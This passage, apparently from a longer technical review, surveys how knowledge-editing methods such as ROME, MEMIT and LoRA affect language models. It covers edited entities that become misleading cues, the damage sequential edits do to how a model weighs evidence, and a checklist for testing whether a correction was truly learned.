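An edit can also turn the edited entity into a misleading cue. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a version of GPT-2 so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When they mentioned the Louvre before asking where Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". The edit also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". A blog post, *but is it really in rome limitations of the rome model*, describes the same tendency after an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model was more likely to produce "Rome" after the tower's name than the original had been to produce "Paris".

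CounterFact missed most of this problem because its questions about similar entities don't mention the edited one. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put a statement of the edited fact before each test question. For example, after an edit that changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the prompt stated this new fact and then asked for Montesquieu's native language. The table shows how often GPT-J gave the right answer a higher probability than the edited one.

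| GPT-J | Edit not mentioned | Edit mentioned | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% | −20 points |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% | −25 points |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | −46 points |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | −42 points |

Mentioning a false fact also harmed the unedited model, as in the experiments with wrong answers placed in the prompt, so the edited models should be compared with its 20-point drop. Models edited with ROME dropped 26 points more than the unedited model, and those edited with MEMIT dropped 22 more, so the edit itself made the mention more misleading. Fine-tuned models dropped only 5 points more, but their edits carried over to paraphrases less well than those made with ROME and MEMIT.

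These figures are from 2023, and later researchers traced part of the problem to attention. According to *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025), ROME and similar methods can produce the new answer by making the model attend too strongly to the edited entity. Preventing this worked well for easily edited facts but considerably reduced the success rate for harder ones. Some edits may therefore succeed only because the model gives the entity's name too much weight relative to the rest of the prompt.

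*KLOD* (2026) uses a training objective designed to preserve the relative output probabilities of answers other than the target, since small shifts could accumulate over many edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) instead edits a conditional memory, and its success rate stayed high through 5,000 edits while unrelated facts were largely preserved. SUIT's narrower keys also reduce spillover, but its 74.2% was measured on questions about similar entities that don't mention the edit, so it isn't directly comparable with results on the harder test from 2023.

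### Edits and the weighing of evidence

These tests all measure how a model answers questions about an edited fact or its neighbours. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, examined how editing affects a model's use of documents about unedited facts. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with several methods, then tested it on 174 facts about other entities, all of which the original model had recalled correctly and confidently.

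Each question came with one of four passages. The first agreed with the model's memory. The others all gave the same different answer, but one presented it as a genuine update, one as a plain claim that was false, and one as a claim backed by unsupported authority. Anand scored the model's preference as:

score = ln(probability of the passage's answer) − ln(probability of the remembered answer)

The score takes this form for the three conflicting passages, and is positive when the model favours the passage. After 1,000 edits with MEMIT, the scores for false passages varied 62% as much from fact to fact as they had before editing, so the model's reliance on its memory over the passage depended less on the fact in question. The average score did not show this change, because increases for some facts cancelled decreases for others.

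A smaller spread does not necessarily cause errors if the model is still most confident when it is right. Anand therefore ranked the decisions by confidence and measured the error rate for the most confident decision, then the top two, and so on until all were included. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Suppose a model gets three of four decisions right, for an accuracy of 75%. If the mistake is its least confident decision, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 25%, which average 6%. If the mistake is its most confident decision, they are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, which average 52%.

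The table shows the main results. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and Anand used a cautious version of it. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. Higher perplexity means that a model predicts ordinary text less well.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of scores, compared with before | Rise in AURC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
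| None | 62.75% | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise, same size as an edit | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Cautious LoRA | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| Strongest random noise | 37.25% | 25.97 | not given | 0.088 |

Anand emphasises the LoRA result because the MMLU score did not change, while AURC rose 20 times as much as it did with the matched noise. In the most confident quarter of the model's decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. A system that answers only when its model is confident would therefore have become less reliable with no change in its MMLU score.

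LoRA nevertheless damaged the model in another way, almost tripling its perplexity. Noise that raised perplexity by nearly as much produced a rise in AURC about four-fifths as large as LoRA's. The unchanged exam score also doesn't rule out many changes in individual answers. All the reported scores are multiples of 1/400, so the test probably had about 400 questions, and newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones.

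MEMIT provides stronger evidence. It raised the model's perplexity only slightly and lowered its exam score by 2.25 points, yet it harmed the model's weighing of evidence more than noise that had ruined the exam score. LoRA made the model rely more on its memory, while MEMIT made it more likely to accept claims in passages. Both reduced its ability to distinguish when each was appropriate.

Anand also ran the whole procedure without edits, which changed nothing. Changing the order of the 1,000 edits made little difference for MEMIT on Qwen, but it mattered more for cautious LoRA on Mistral, where the rise in AURC ranged from 0.047 to 0.149. In another control, Anand trained each edit towards a different edit's answer. After 100 edits, this reproduced the whole effect of a more aggressive LoRA, so Anand attributed that result to fine-tuning in general and left it out of the main findings.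 After 1,000 edits, this control destroyed the model, so Anand couldn't use it to settle the question for the other methods.

Most of the edits came from CounterFact and taught the model false answers, and this training on falsehoods might itself affect how the model treats evidence. The effect went in the same direction with another dataset, ZsRE, but only 66 test facts remained.

The damage came from more than one of the five layers that MEMIT had edited. Applying the edit to any one layer alone barely changed the spread of scores, and undoing it in any one layer recovered only about half of the loss.

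Anand then tested whether the effect matters when a model answers from retrieved documents. For each question, every version of the model received the same three documents, one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 45.4% after MEMIT and 47.1% after cautious LoRA. Ordinary searches would rarely return such an even conflict, so these figures likely overstate the loss in everyday use. The score predicted which versions of the model would do worst, but for MEMIT it didn't predict which questions they would get wrong.

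Editing broke some models. With published settings, AlphaEdit reduced Qwen's MMLU score to 27.5%, and MEMIT reduced Mistral's to 24.25%, even though both edited models still gave the new answer to every edited question. The damage from AlphaEdit depended on the order and batch size of the edits, which a single test would not show. Qwen scored 51.75% with the same edits in another order and 57.5% with larger batches.

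### What a test of a correction must include

The usual tests check whether the model gives the new answer to the edited question, gives it to paraphrases of that question, and keeps unrelated answers the same. A model can pass all three by learning a response that fails in a real conversation. Suppose developers correct a model that gives London as the birthplace of the journalist from Glasgow. The table lists what they would need to check before concluding that the model had learned the correction.

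| Test | Example | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before the edit | Does the model say London in several wordings? | There was no stable wrong answer to correct |
| Let the model write freely | Ask for a short biography | It returns to London after first giving Glasgow |
| Add cues for the old answer | Mention London or the BBC, including in a user's message | A cue overrides the correction |
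| Leave out the training text | Ask without the article that supplied the fact | The model needs that article to recall it |
| Ask what follows from the fact | Was the journalist born in Scotland? | The model learned an answer but not its consequences |
| Mention the edit, then ask about others | Where was another BBC journalist born? | The correction has become a misleading cue |
| Offer good and bad evidence | Show a birth certificate, then an anonymous post | The model clings to Glasgow or believes anything |
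| Repeat after many edits | Test general ability and the use of documents on unedited facts | The correction came at the expense of other abilities |

Developers should also give the unedited model the same prompts, include a neutral sentence as a control for the cues, and try the edits in more than one order.

The test with good and bad evidence is needed because a model that says "Glasgow" whatever the prompt contains would get a perfect score for resisting doubt but would ignore proof that the correction was wrong. Developers would then have to edit it again, which may not fully work. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) edited the same facts in three rounds. With no evidence in the prompt, the model chose the target answer 33.7% of the time before editing and 79.4% after a first round with AlphaEdit. Two other editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit, reached only 41.9% and 37.3%, so they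 had barely changed what the model remembered. When the third round taught the target answer again, none of the three editors got back to its first-round result.
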